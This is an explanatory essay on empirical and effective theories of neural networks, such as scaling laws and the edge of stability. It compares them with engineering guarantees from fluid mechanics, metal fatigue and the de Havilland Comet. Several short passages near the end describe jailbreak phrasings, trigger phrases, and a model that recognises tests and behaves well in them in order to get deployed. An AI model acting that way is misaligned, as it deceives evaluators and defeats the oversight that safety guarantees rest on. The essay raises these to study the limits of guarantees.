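# Effective and empirical theories of neural networks, and what they can guarantee

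## Empirical laws, effective theories and kinds of guarantee

Neural networks, which run today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems, are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable constants. A computer sets these constants by making repeated small corrections on examples. Designers can write down every rule by which a network computes and learns, but nobody can work out from those rules what a large network will do. Researchers have instead found a few simple regularities in the overall behaviour of networks, mostly by measurement, and have built partial theories that explain some of them. Engineers in older fields also make promises based on formulas they fitted to data rather than derived, so the lack of a complete theory does not by itself rule out dependable promises about AI systems. But anyone making such a promise has to be exact about what kind of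 knowledge a formula represents and what kind of promise it is meant to support.

### Laws, theories and where they stop

A first-principles theory derives behaviour from the exact rules of a system. An empirical law (or phenomenological law) is a formula fitted to measurements that relates observable quantities without explaining why the relation holds. An effective theory keeps only the variables that matter at a chosen scale and holds within a stated range. The history of gravity has examples of all three, and the same formula sometimes appears in different roles.

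Galileo found that, when air resistance is negligible, a falling body of any mass gains speed at a constant rate (9.8 metres per second every second, in modern units). By this rule a stone falls 200 metres in about 6.4 seconds. This was an empirical law, as Galileo had no deeper theory to derive it from. The law itself did not show how far above the ground it would hold.

Newton's law of gravitation, under which the pull weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, supplied the missing piece. Phillips, in *Building light nuclei from neutrons, protons, and pions*, works the case through for the energy it takes to lift a mass m to a height h. Constant acceleration gives mgh. Newton's law gives

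ΔU = mgh (1 − h/R + h²/R² − …),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. The school formula is the first term of this series, and its relative error is about h/R. At 200 metres that comes to 0.003 percent, and at the few hundred kilometres where the space shuttle flew, to roughly 5 percent. A satellite in geostationary orbit is some 36,000 kilometres up. There h is larger than R, the series no longer converges, and mgh is more than six times too large. Galileo's formula stayed the same throughout. Newton's theory added its range of validity, meaning the conditions under which somebody has shown a law or effective theory to hold, and so turned an empirical law into an effective theory.

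Newton's theory is also accurate only within a limited range. The point at which Mercury passes closest to the Sun advances with each orbit, slightly faster than the pull of the other planets can explain. Urbain Le Verrier put the excess at 35 arcseconds per century in 1859, and Simon Newcomb later corrected it to 43. Some astronomers searched for an unseen planet. Einstein's general relativity later explained the 43 arcseconds, and it reduces to Newton's law when gravity is weak and motion is slow.

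Wells (2011) argues in *When effective theories predict* that physicists could have got part of the way to general relativity's results without Einstein. He treats Newton's law as incomplete and adds a small correction of unknown size, changing the gravitational potential from 1/r to (1/r)(1 + a/r), up to a constant factor, where a is an unknown length. The orbit then advances by 2πa/ρ per revolution, where ρ measures the orbit's size. Fitting the formula to Mercury's 43 arcseconds per century gives a value for a of about 4.5 kilometres. With that value, the formula predicts 8.7 arcseconds per century for Venus and 3.9 for the Earth, close to general relativity's 8.6 and 3.8. Wells also tries a correction that falls off faster with distance, (1/r)(1 + b²/r²). It fits Mercury equally well but predicts 4.4 for Venus and 1.4 for the Earth. Mercury's orbit alone therefore cannot distinguish the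 two formulas, even though their predictions for Venus differ by a factor of two.

So there are two ways to arrive at an effective theory. One can derive it from below, by starting from more exact rules and dropping terms that are provably small, in which case the dropped terms show where the theory fails. Or one can fit it from above, by choosing a form and letting measurements set the constants, in which case the range has to come from further measurements. Phillips's definition allows both, since the underlying dynamics "may be known or unknown". For neural networks, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call the route from exact rules "bottom-up" and the route from observations "top-down". (Particle physicists tend to use the two words the other way round.)

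### What a network computes and how it learns

A network takes in a list of numbers. Its first layer multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear step such as replacing every negative number with zero, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with its own matrix. *Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the weights, the matrix entries that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use, from the activations, the values that pass through the layers for a particular input. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A chatbot writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again.

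The loss measures how badly a model predicts data. For a language model, it is the average surprise per token of unseen text, where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 means a surprise of 0, and a probability of one quarter means a surprise of ln 4, or 1.39. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens. This number of tokens is called the perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

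Training lowers the loss. The computer runs the network on a batch of text and works out the gradient, a list showing how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Large models go through this loop a great many times, and chatbots then get further rounds of training on other objectives, such as human ratings of their answers. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients that together fix the process: the architecture (how the layers fit together), the data, the task (the loss or other objective) and the learning rule, including the starting weights.

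One might expect the final loss to depend on all this in some hopelessly tangled way. Within a family of similar architectures it mostly does not. It follows a scaling law, an empirical law that gives the loss or another score as a function of model size, data or compute, usually as a power law. In its simplest form, with C for compute,

L = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants fitted to training runs. (Many fits add a further constant for the part of text that no model could predict.) On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. If α were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, whether the increase were from a small model to a medium one or from a large model to an enormous one. Several theories try to explain why the line is straight. None of them, Simon and colleagues report, can reliably calculate the exponent in advance for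 realistic data and architectures, and so the scaling law is at present where Galileo's rule was before Newton.

Another regularity concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss surface at the current weights (the top eigenvalue of its Hessian matrix). When every training step uses the whole dataset, sharpness typically climbs and then hovers near 2/η. Theorists have got further here. They can explain why sharpness levels off near that value, but they still lack a quantitative account of the climb for realistic networks.

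This difficulty comes from how a network's parts interact, not from secrecy. Companies do keep the weights of their best models confidential, but they are hardly better placed than outsiders to calculate what those weights will do. Anyone who runs the training can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. A physicist has to infer the laws of nature from outside, but a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, so the theory cannot fail to match the object. However, there may be anything from millions to trillions of weights, each one's effect depends on the values of the others, and the function nests many nonlinear steps inside one another. The data are just as difficult to deal with, because researchers can inspect every training example and still have no compact description of natural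 text.

The exact rules tell us what a network computes on a given prompt, because we can follow them by running the network. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. We lack a way to get from the rules to a statement about many cases at once. Empirical laws cover many cases, but Nguyen warns that in deep learning they usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that Galileo studied on the ground also holds the Moon in its orbit.

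### Four promises about one chatbot

Suppose a company wants to promise that its chatbot "will not give dangerous advice". It first has to settle what counts as dangerous and who decides. Suppose it has done that, then reads a random sample of 10,000 conversations from one month's traffic and finds dangerous advice in four. The company's claim can now take four forms.

| Kind of promise | The sentence about the chatbot | What it needs |
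|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | In a sample of 10,000 conversations next month, four will contain dangerous advice. | Next month resembles this one. |
| Prediction interval | In a sample of 10,000 conversations next month, between 0 and 12 will contain dangerous advice (95 percent interval). | This month's and next month's conversations are exchangeable. |
| Statistical bound | With 95 percent confidence, the chatbot gives dangerous advice in at most 9.2 of every 10,000 conversations. | The sample consists of independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the promise covers only that distribution. |
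| Worst-case bound | In every conversation belonging to the set S, the chatbot gives no dangerous advice. | A proof, an exhaustive check or a design that makes it true, and an exact definition of S. |

The point prediction is the easiest to make and commits the company to the least. If next month's count were nine, nobody could say that the method had failed, because the prediction sets no limit on its error. A guarantee, in the sense that matters for safety, is a statement that behaviour will stay within a given limit, together with the assumptions and confidence on which it rests. A point prediction alone is therefore not a guarantee, even if it turns out to be accurate.

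The interval sets a limit on the later count, but a very wide one, because it is based on only four failures. It assumes exchangeability, which means that test cases and later cases could be swapped without changing their joint probability. If that holds, intervals built by this method from one month's failures will contain the number of failures in an equal sample the next month at least 95 percent of the time. A new version of the model would break the assumption, as would a trick for getting round the chatbot's restrictions that spread among its users between the two samples.

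The statistical bound applies to the underlying rate, which nobody observes directly, and not to next month's count. "95 percent confidence" again describes the method, meaning that the true rate would lie below the calculated limit in at least 95 of 100 such exercises. This is a real and often useful guarantee, but it still allows some dangerous replies. On a service with a million conversations a day, a rate at the limit would mean more than 900 of them daily.

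A statistical bound limits how often failures occur in a distribution D, so that P(failure) ≤ ε for a conversation drawn from D, while a worst-case bound rules out failure for every x in a set S. Sampling can't prove the worst-case bound unless it covers all of S. The company's four failures already refute that bound for any S that contains them, and a sample of 10,000 with no failures would not have proved it. Some systems do satisfy it, such as one that can only pick replies from a list that people have checked in advance. When a chatbot draws its tokens at random, however, almost any text may have some tiny probability of appearing. The best available guarantee may then combine the two bounds by requiring that, for every prompt in S, the probability of a dangerous reply is at most ε.

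The difference matters most when somebody is trying to cause the failure. A model that fails 4 times in 10,000 could still give dangerous advice every time it sees a particular phrase that ordinary users rarely type, and someone who knows the phrase could cause the failure at will. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly says that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely when its inputs change or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt.

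Developers and regulators increasingly combine such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can include any of the four promises. The danger is that one promise gets replaced by another unnoticed, for example when the evidence is a low measured failure rate but the conclusion is that the system "will not" fail.

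### Averages and worst cases

Nearly all the laws found so far for neural networks are average-case predictions, which describe typical behaviour over many inputs, weights or training runs. Simon and colleagues regard this as a strength. The emerging theory they call learning mechanics puts accurate average-case predictions ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds, much as the physics of gases describes pressure and temperature rather than individual molecules. The record of classical learning theory supports them. It gave clean guarantees for simple models, but deep networks learn and generalise better than those guarantees can explain. Simon and colleagues also want their theory to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" and to be explicit about where it breaks down. Still, a theory of averages could meet all its own standards without covering the one phrase in the example above.

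Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want effective theories to support worst-case guarantees. They start from coarse-graining, which replaces many fine details with fewer summary variables, and look for versions of it with separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary without changing coarse behaviour by more than a known amount. They hope to show that, given the effective description, no disturbance confined to the discarded details can change a chosen observable by more than ε. If the observable were some measure of dangerous advice, that would be a worst-case bound, but only over the details that the description leaves out. A prompt that acted through the retained variables could still cause harm, which would need a separate bound.

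Greenspan and colleagues present this as a research programme. The version they think reasonably achievable is probabilistic, and they expect that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones. So one group has working laws that mostly concern averages, while the other has a clear idea of the bound that safety would need but does not yet have it. The central question about effective and empirical theories of neural networks is how far knowledge of averages can support guarantees about rare and worst cases, and under which assumptions.

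## How engineers make promises from laws they cannot derive

Engineers have a procedure for getting from averages to guarantees. They measure how something behaves, fit a formula to the measurements and find the range over which the formula holds. Because the fitted curve describes a typical specimen and a real structure may contain a poor one, they replace the curve with a lower limit that nearly all specimens exceed. They then apply a safety factor for whatever the measurements left out, and keep inspecting the product in service. None of this requires deriving the formula. But it does depend on assumptions about the materials, the loads and the tests, and people have died when one of those assumptions was false.

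### Pipes and scale models

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Much like the rules of a neural network, they are short and complete but seldom let anyone predict directly what will happen. If water moves slowly through a pipe, it travels in smooth layers (laminar flow), and engineers can calculate the friction exactly from the equations. If it moves faster, it breaks up into eddies (turbulence), and no one has derived a formula for the friction.

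Even a deep result about the equations makes little difference here. In September 2026 a team of AI agents settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years by proving that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Real fluids consist of molecules, so the proof has no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Freiberger likewise writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (2026) that the proof does not affect the practical uses of the equations.

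Engineers rely instead on a quantity named after Osborne Reynolds, who in 1883 injected a thin stream of dye into water flowing through a glass pipe and watched for eddies. The Reynolds number is

Re = U D / ν,

where U is the average speed, D the pipe's diameter and ν the kinematic viscosity (the fluid's resistance to shearing, divided by its density). The units cancel. Reynolds found that turbulence typically appeared above about 2,000, though the result was very sensitive to disturbances, as Physics Today's *New experiments set the scale for the onset of turbulence* (2004) recounts. For water in a pipe two centimetres wide, that is a speed of about ten centimetres per second.

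Textbooks long put the threshold for turbulence in a pipe at a Reynolds number anywhere from 1,700 to 2,300. Avila (2011), in *The Onset of Turbulence in Pipe Flow*, narrowed this down with a glass pipe 15 metres long and 4 millimetres wide. Her team set off single patches of turbulence with a tiny jet of water and recorded whether they split in two further downstream. They compared the splitting times with earlier measurements of how long such patches last before dying out, and found that splitting overtakes decay at 2,040, give or take 10. But without the jet, the flow in the same carefully aligned pipe stayed smooth up to 4,400. The threshold therefore shows where turbulence can keep itself going once started, but whether it starts depends on the disturbance.

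The Reynolds number is also what makes scale models work. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Dynamic Similarity* shows why by rewriting the equations with speeds in multiples of a reference speed and lengths in multiples of a reference length. For a fluid of constant density they become, in words,

acceleration = − pressure gradient + (1/Re) × viscous term.

Size, speed, density and viscosity now appear only through Re. Two flows with the same boundary shape and the same Re therefore obey the same equation and have the same pattern, apart from scale, even though nobody has solved for it.

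Suppose an engineer wants to know the pressure needed to push water at 1 metre per second through a smooth pipe 1 metre wide. The flow is turbulent, with a Reynolds number (Re) of about a million. Water moving at 10 metres per second through a model pipe 10 centimetres wide has the same Reynolds number, so the engineer can measure the pressure drop in the model instead of calculating the turbulent flow. When Re is the same, the pressure drop per metre is proportional to U²/D, where U is the water's speed and D is the pipe's width. If the pressure falls by 5,900 pascals per metre in the model, it will fall by 5.9 pascals per metre in the full-size pipe.

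Matching the Reynolds number is often impossible. Embry-Riddle's example is a light aircraft that cruises at 50 metres per second with a Reynolds number of 5.1 million, based on the width of its wing from front to back. A one-seventh-scale model at the same speed reaches only 0.7 million. To make up the difference, the tunnel would have to blow at 350 metres per second, which is faster than sound, and the air would compress in ways that it does not around the real aircraft. Engineers can use a pressurised or very cold tunnel, or measure at several lower Reynolds numbers and extrapolate with a fitted power law. In the university's example, extrapolation is satisfactory only from data above about 2 million.

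Someone has to test where a fitted law stops being accurate. For smooth pipes at Reynolds numbers (Re) below about 100,000, engineers use a formula that Blasius fitted in 1913, in which friction falls as Re^(−1/4). For faster flows they long used Prandtl's "universal" law, a logarithmic formula whose two constants came from experiments at Reynolds numbers up to 3.2 million. *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow* (McKeon, Zagarola and Smits, 2005) checked both against data from a Princeton facility that reaches 35 million. Blasius's formula was within 1.4 percent of the measurements in its own range. Prandtl's was equally close up to 410,000, but was off by 2 percent at 1.8 million and 3 percent at 4 million.

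To find where the logarithmic law is valid, McKeon and colleagues refitted it to many different stretches of the data. If the law holds throughout a range, every stretch within it should give the same constants. After the team set aside one outlying measurement, the constants agreed for Reynolds numbers between 310,000 and 18 million, and the refitted law matched the data there to within 0.5 percent. Above 18 million the constants drifted. The team thought a correction to its pressure readings was a more likely cause than a change in the flow.

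An error of 3 percent is harmless in most pipes, but extrapolating the wrong formula can produce a much larger one. At a Reynolds number of 35 million, Blasius's power law gives a friction factor of 0.0041, while the measured value is close to 0.0070. An engineer who trusted the law because it had worked so well at Reynolds numbers below 100,000 would buy a pump that supplied about 60 percent of the pressure needed. For everyday design, engineers read friction off the Moody chart, which also covers rough pipes. NPTEL's *Viscous Incompressible Flow* describes the chart as accurate to within 15 percent. Engineers can tolerate an error that large because they know its size and can buy a bigger pump to allow for it.

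### From the typical specimen to the weak one

Metal can break under a load far smaller than the one that would break it at once, if the load comes and goes often enough. This is fatigue. A tiny crack starts at a scratch or a corner and lengthens slightly with each cycle. Engineers can't work out from the arrangement of the atoms when a given part will fail, so they load and unload many specimens until they break and plot the stress S against the number of cycles N. In the middle of its range the resulting S–N curve is often close to a power law,

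N = C / S^m,

where C and m are fitted constants. If m were 5, raising the stress by 10 percent would shorten the life by 38 percent, and doubling it would shorten the life by 97 percent. The law has limits at both ends. Very high stresses deform the metal permanently, while at low stresses the curve for many steels flattens out.

Specimens that look identical can have very different lifetimes at the same stress. A curve through the middle of the data predicts the typical lifetime well, but engineers can't promise that lifetime, because about half of all specimens will fail sooner. They have to promise a shorter one that weak specimens also exceed.

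US rules for large aircraft specify how much variation in material strength a design must allow for. Under eCFR's *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*, if the failure of a single part would make a component lose its structural integrity, the material's strength must exceed the design value with 99 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence. If other parts would safely take over the load, 90 percent probability is enough, at the same confidence. Engineers call these A-basis and B-basis values, the terms used in the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-17-1F*. The rule applies to strength, but the same statistics can put a lower limit on fatigue life.

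The number of specimens this takes is easy to derive. Let q be the strength that exactly 99 percent of all such specimens exceed. Nobody knows q. Test n specimens drawn at random, and use the weakest result as the design value. The method gives too high a value only if the weakest result lies above q, which means that all n specimens came from the strongest 99 percent. The chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, and for 95 percent confidence it must be no more than 5 percent:

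0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The manufacturer therefore needs 299 specimens. With 90 percent in place of 99, the same calculation gives 28.4, and so 29 specimens.

This derivation assumes only that the distribution of strengths is continuous, which is why *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits* can give the required sample sizes in a single table for all materials. Manufacturers can use fewer specimens if they assume a particular distribution. With 30 specimens and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the 99 percent design value is the sample's average minus 3.06 standard deviations. The true value of q would be only 2.33 standard deviations below the true average, and the larger multiplier allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. But this method relies on strengths following the bell curve far out in the tail, where 30 specimens provide almost no information.

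Either way, the result is a statistical bound, and the arithmetic would be the same for a chatbot. If 299 randomly drawn conversations contain no failure, the failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. (A limit of one in a million would take about three million conversations, which is why testing alone struggles with very rare failures.)

The design value accounts only for variation in the material. Designers add a safety factor because loads may be heavier than expected, a mechanic may scratch the surface, or the calculated stresses may be wrong. If the design value is 400 megapascals and the factor is 1.5, the stress in any part may not exceed 267 megapascals under the largest expected load. For fatigue, designers often apply a factor to the number of cycles instead. These factors come from experience and convention, and nobody knows exactly what probability of failure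 remains.

Inspection deals with part of what remains. If engineers know how fast a crack grows, they can schedule inspections so that a crack too small to find at one visit will not become dangerous before the next. They also have to show that inspectors find cracks. According to AFGROW, a reference site on crack growth, the number of trials needed for a single crack size depends only on the chosen detection probability and confidence. By the calculation above, an inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 has demonstrated a detection probability of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence.

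### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952 as the first pressurised passenger jet, was tested more than the rules required. In normal flight, its cabin pressure exceeded the outside pressure by about 8.25 pounds per square inch, here called P. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the tests. The rules required a proof test, a single overload to show that the cabin would hold, at 1.33P. De Havilland took a prototype fuselage to as much as 2P, pressurising it about 30 times between P and 2P and then another 2,000 times to slightly above P. In 1953, when regulators began to ask for fatigue tests of pressurised cabins, the company tested the same fuselage again. It went through 16,000 cycles between zero and P before it cracked at the corner of a squarish window, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin over the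 planned life of 10,000 cycles.

In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up in the air near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers modified every part they thought might have caused the accident, but they had not listed cabin fatigue as a possible cause. Flights resumed on March 23, and on April 8 another Comet, with 900 flights behind it, broke up near Naples and killed 21. Investigators then submerged a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin. It had already made 1,230 flights, and after 1,830 more cycles the cabin failed at the corner of a window. The wreckage from Elba also showed fatigue at a window corner. Too little of the Naples aircraft was recovered for a definite finding, but the same explanation fitted.

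De Havilland had calculated an average stress near the corners of less than half the metal's ultimate strength, but the stress at the corners themselves was far higher. When the company overloaded the prototype, the metal there stretched permanently and became more resistant to fatigue, a process the FAA calls cold-working. IMechE's *Readers letters* describes the earlier tests as having "relieved the stress concentrations" around the openings. No Comet in service had been through such an overload, so the company's figure of 16,000 cycles was correct for the prototype but did not apply to the aircraft in service.

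The sample was also a single fuselage, so the rule that gave 299 and 29 supports only the claim that at least 5 percent of such fuselages will last longer than the one tested. But a bigger sample would not have saved the Comet. If de Havilland had overloaded 299 fuselages before the fatigue test, its statistical bound would have applied to overloaded fuselages, not to production ones. A normal safety factor would not have covered the gap either, since the prototype lasted almost 18 times as long as the Naples aircraft. Treating the test fuselage and the production fuselages alike would have helped. A British rule of 1956 accordingly required fatigue tests on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

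### Does a trained network meet the same conditions?

The promises that held depended on five conditions. The material was stable, engineers knew the loads, the specimens they tested resembled the parts in service, failure was gradual or inspectors could catch it, and no opponent was looking for the weak point. Neural networks meet some of these conditions better than metal does, but barely meet others.

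A network is stable in that its weights do not corrode or tire, and every copy of the file is identical, so no copy is weaker than the rest. But developers keep replacing the file. A model with further training is in effect a new material, and changing the instructions or tools that surround a model can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. The aviation rule accepts test results only for material that meets an approved specification. A developer can do something similar by freezing the whole system, attaching the promise to that version and repeating the tests after any change. That works, but it requires a lot of testing from companies that update their models every few weeks.

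Loads are harder to specify for a chatbot, because they are whatever people type, whereas De Havilland knew the cabin pressure of every flight in advance. Aircraft designers did have to measure the strength of gusts, and a company can similarly sample its real traffic and narrow the permitted uses. But a cabin that holds at 2P will also hold at P, so one severe pressure test covers all the milder cases. (The Comet shows that even this fails for fatigue, where the severe test extended the test cabin's life.) Nobody has found a scale of difficulty for prompts on which passing a hard one guarantees passing all the easier ones, and sampling can't supply one. For example, a model may refuse a blatant request for help with a crime and comply with a politely worded version.

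A developer can test the same network that will go into service, because running it on a test prompt leaves its weights unchanged. De Havilland could not do this with the Comet. But developers can still make a similar mistake to de Havilland's. They often find failures, train the model on them and then report its score on similar tests. The training improves the model on what those tests cover, as the overload strengthened the window corners, so the score may be a poor guide to its behaviour on other prompts. Developers can avoid this by using fresh tests that play no part in training. But unlike a fuselage, a model may be able to recognise a test and behave differently in one, and then fresh tests don't help.

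Predicting a large model's behavior from small ones is also difficult because the small models are scale models, and networks have no established equivalent of the Reynolds number. NASA's *Similarity Parameters* points out that if the Reynolds numbers in a test and in flight are very different, the test will predict the wrong forces. Researchers have rules for carrying a learning rate over from a small network to a large one, but these are only a partial substitute, because the two networks can still behave differently in other ways.

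Failure in metal usually starts with a crack that an inspector could find. A chatbot can give a thousand good answers and then a dangerous one with no visible warning. Anyone with the weights can inspect them, but nobody knows in general what a warning sign would look like there. However, developers can inspect a chatbot's outputs far more thoroughly than an airline can inspect wings. A second system can check every answer before it reaches the user, and an operator can require human approval for actions that would be hard to undo. By contrast, an airline can't see how a flight turns out before deciding whether to allow it. Developers can therefore catch failures before they do harm when there is time to check and the checker can recognise a bad output. They can't rely on this where a single unchecked action could do serious damage.

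The calculation behind the 299 specimens requires random draws, a condition that a public chatbot clearly fails. An attacker who has found a phrase that triggers failures can use it deliberately, whereas gusts hit the corners of windows only by chance. In Avila's pipe, a mild physical analogue, tests without a disturbance at a Reynolds number of 4,000 would have shown smooth flow every time, but one small jet would have made the flow turbulent. A model that behaved well in tests in order to get deployed would also be an opponent, with more knowledge of the weak points than its testers had.

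Security engineers make useful promises even when they face opponents. They pay people to attack the system, limit the number of attempts and report how much effort a break-in took. This gives evidence about the attackers they hired, but a cleverer attacker may need far less effort. Keeping opponents away from the input is more dependable. A frozen model that reads temperature sensors inside one factory, and can only raise an alarm, works under known conditions and has no hostile users unless someone tampers with the sensors. An engineer could treat it much like an aluminium panel, by testing a sample, setting a lower limit, adding a margin and checking it regularly. If the company put the same weights behind a public chat window, it would need a separate argument about attackers, which no number of randomly drawn test conversations could provide.

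## Choosing a quantity that obeys a law

Researchers training a network with a billion weights can plot a billion numbers at every step, and the activations and gradients add many more. Hardly any of these numbers follow a simple law. The path of a single weight depends on the random starting values and the order of the examples, so a second run with a different start produces a different path. Researchers must therefore first find the right quantity to measure, whereas engineers who study metal fatigue have an obvious one, the number of cycles until a specimen breaks.

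### Averages and axes

Simon and colleagues observe that the quantities that follow laws most closely are usually aggregates over many weights or samples. This is partly because averaging reduces noise. If n independent contributions each vary with standard deviation σ, their average varies with standard deviation σ/√n. Suppose a language model's loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3. Its average over a million independent tokens would have a standard deviation of only 0.003. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure is somewhat larger, but the average is still steady enough to show how loss changes with model size. The loss on a single token varies too much to show this.

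A steady quantity isn't necessarily useful. The average of all the weights in a network is steady, typically close to zero, but we learn almost nothing from it. A good macroscopic variable should depend on a few known settings, such as the learning rate, and hardly at all on the random initial weights. The relation should also hold in networks that weren't used to find it, because anyone who tries a thousand statistics will find a few that fall on a straight line by chance. If the variable is meant to support a guarantee, it must also be relevant to the property being guaranteed, which turns out to be the hardest requirement to meet.

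Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregates obey no simple law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss surface, is an example. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained the same network at several learning rates η. When they plotted sharpness against the number of steps, each run gave a different curve. When they used the number of steps times η instead, the curves coincided at first, because 100 steps at 0.01 took the network to about the same place as 50 steps at 0.02. Each run left the shared curve when its sharpness reached 2/η. Many, but not all, of their networks behaved this way.

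Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, did something similar for optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into steps. Many optimisers use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the new one. If β is 0.9 and the gradient stays constant, the steps grow to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times their original size, so a learning rate of 0.01 acts like 0.1. Lee and Lee trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using ten optimisers and a very wide range of learning rates. When they multiplied each learning rate by its optimiser's factor, the curves for final loss and sharpness almost coincided, except at high learning rates. The rescaling does part of what the Reynolds number does for pipes, because it accounts for differences between optimisers, but each of the three architectures they tried still had its own curve.

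### Why the threshold is 2/η

The point where the runs separate comes from a short calculation. Take a loss with a single weight x and constant curvature c, so that L = ½cx². The gradient is cx, and one training step gives

new x = x − ηcx = (1 − ηc) x.

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If ηc is less than 1, the weight moves smoothly towards the minimum. If ηc is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. If ηc is more than 2, meaning c exceeds 2/η, each jump is longer than the last and the process diverges.

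Cohen and colleagues give an example with a curvature of 20, where the largest safe learning rate is 0.1. Starting at a distance of 1 from the minimum, the weight moves as follows at learning rates just below and just above that limit:

| Steps taken | η = 0.09 (factor −0.8) | η = 0.11 (factor −1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 9,100 |

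A quadratic loss with many weights has a separate curvature along each of its principal directions, and movement along one does not affect movement along the others. A single direction with curvature above 2/η is enough to make the whole run diverge, so stability depends on the largest curvature rather than the average.

Textbooks turn this into a guarantee called the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds some value ℓ, every step lowers the loss by at least

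(η/2)(2 − ηℓ) × (length of the gradient)².

This is positive whenever ℓ is below 2/η. It is a genuine worst-case bound, since it covers every loss function that meets the condition.

### What happens in real networks

Real networks usually don't meet the condition. In one of Cohen and colleagues' runs, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic calculation predicts. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but the run did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, while the loss kept falling over long stretches, with many short rises. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and the climb that leads to it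 progressive sharpening.

They also changed the learning rate during training. They trained a network until its sharpness settled at a threshold of 200, then cut the learning rate at step 6,000, which raised the threshold to 300. The sharpness started climbing at once and stopped only at the new threshold. This is better evidence than matching curves, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect followed. They also tested a common form of momentum, for which the quadratic calculation moves the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there.

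The pattern held in eleven small architectures with two different loss functions, in a transformer (the kind of network behind today's chatbots) trained on a small text dataset, and in standard image networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Avoiding the edge is possible but slow. One of the image networks would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas at 0.16 it finished training in 329 steps. The pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy, the surprise-based loss that language models use, sharpness often drops near the end of training. In shallow or very wide networks, or on easy data, sharpness may rise only a little.

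A more serious limitation is that all these runs used the whole dataset at every step. Developers of large models train on batches instead, and Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness then need not settle at a value predictable from the settings. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that each batch has its own loss surface, so stability depends on how the surfaces vary between batches as well as on their average. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore proposed measuring the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient and averaging the results. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that this "batch sharpness" levels off at 2/η while the ordinary sharpness stays lower, so the law carried over to batch training once researchers changed the quantity it described.

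Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, had to change the quantity again for language models. They paused training at various points, replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation, and simulated further training on that. The simulation diverged at every learning rate, even though the real training was stable, because the loss curves downwards in some directions. In those directions c is negative, so the factor 1 − ηc is greater than 1 for any η. Once they had removed this effect, the simulation in one run stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the real run was close to its stability limit.

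The same result held at most of the points checked, in models with up to 787 million weights. But the effect vanished when the batches were too small or when the learning rate became small enough, as it can after the planned reduction late in training. The law might therefore no longer apply to a finished language model.

### Why training does not blow up

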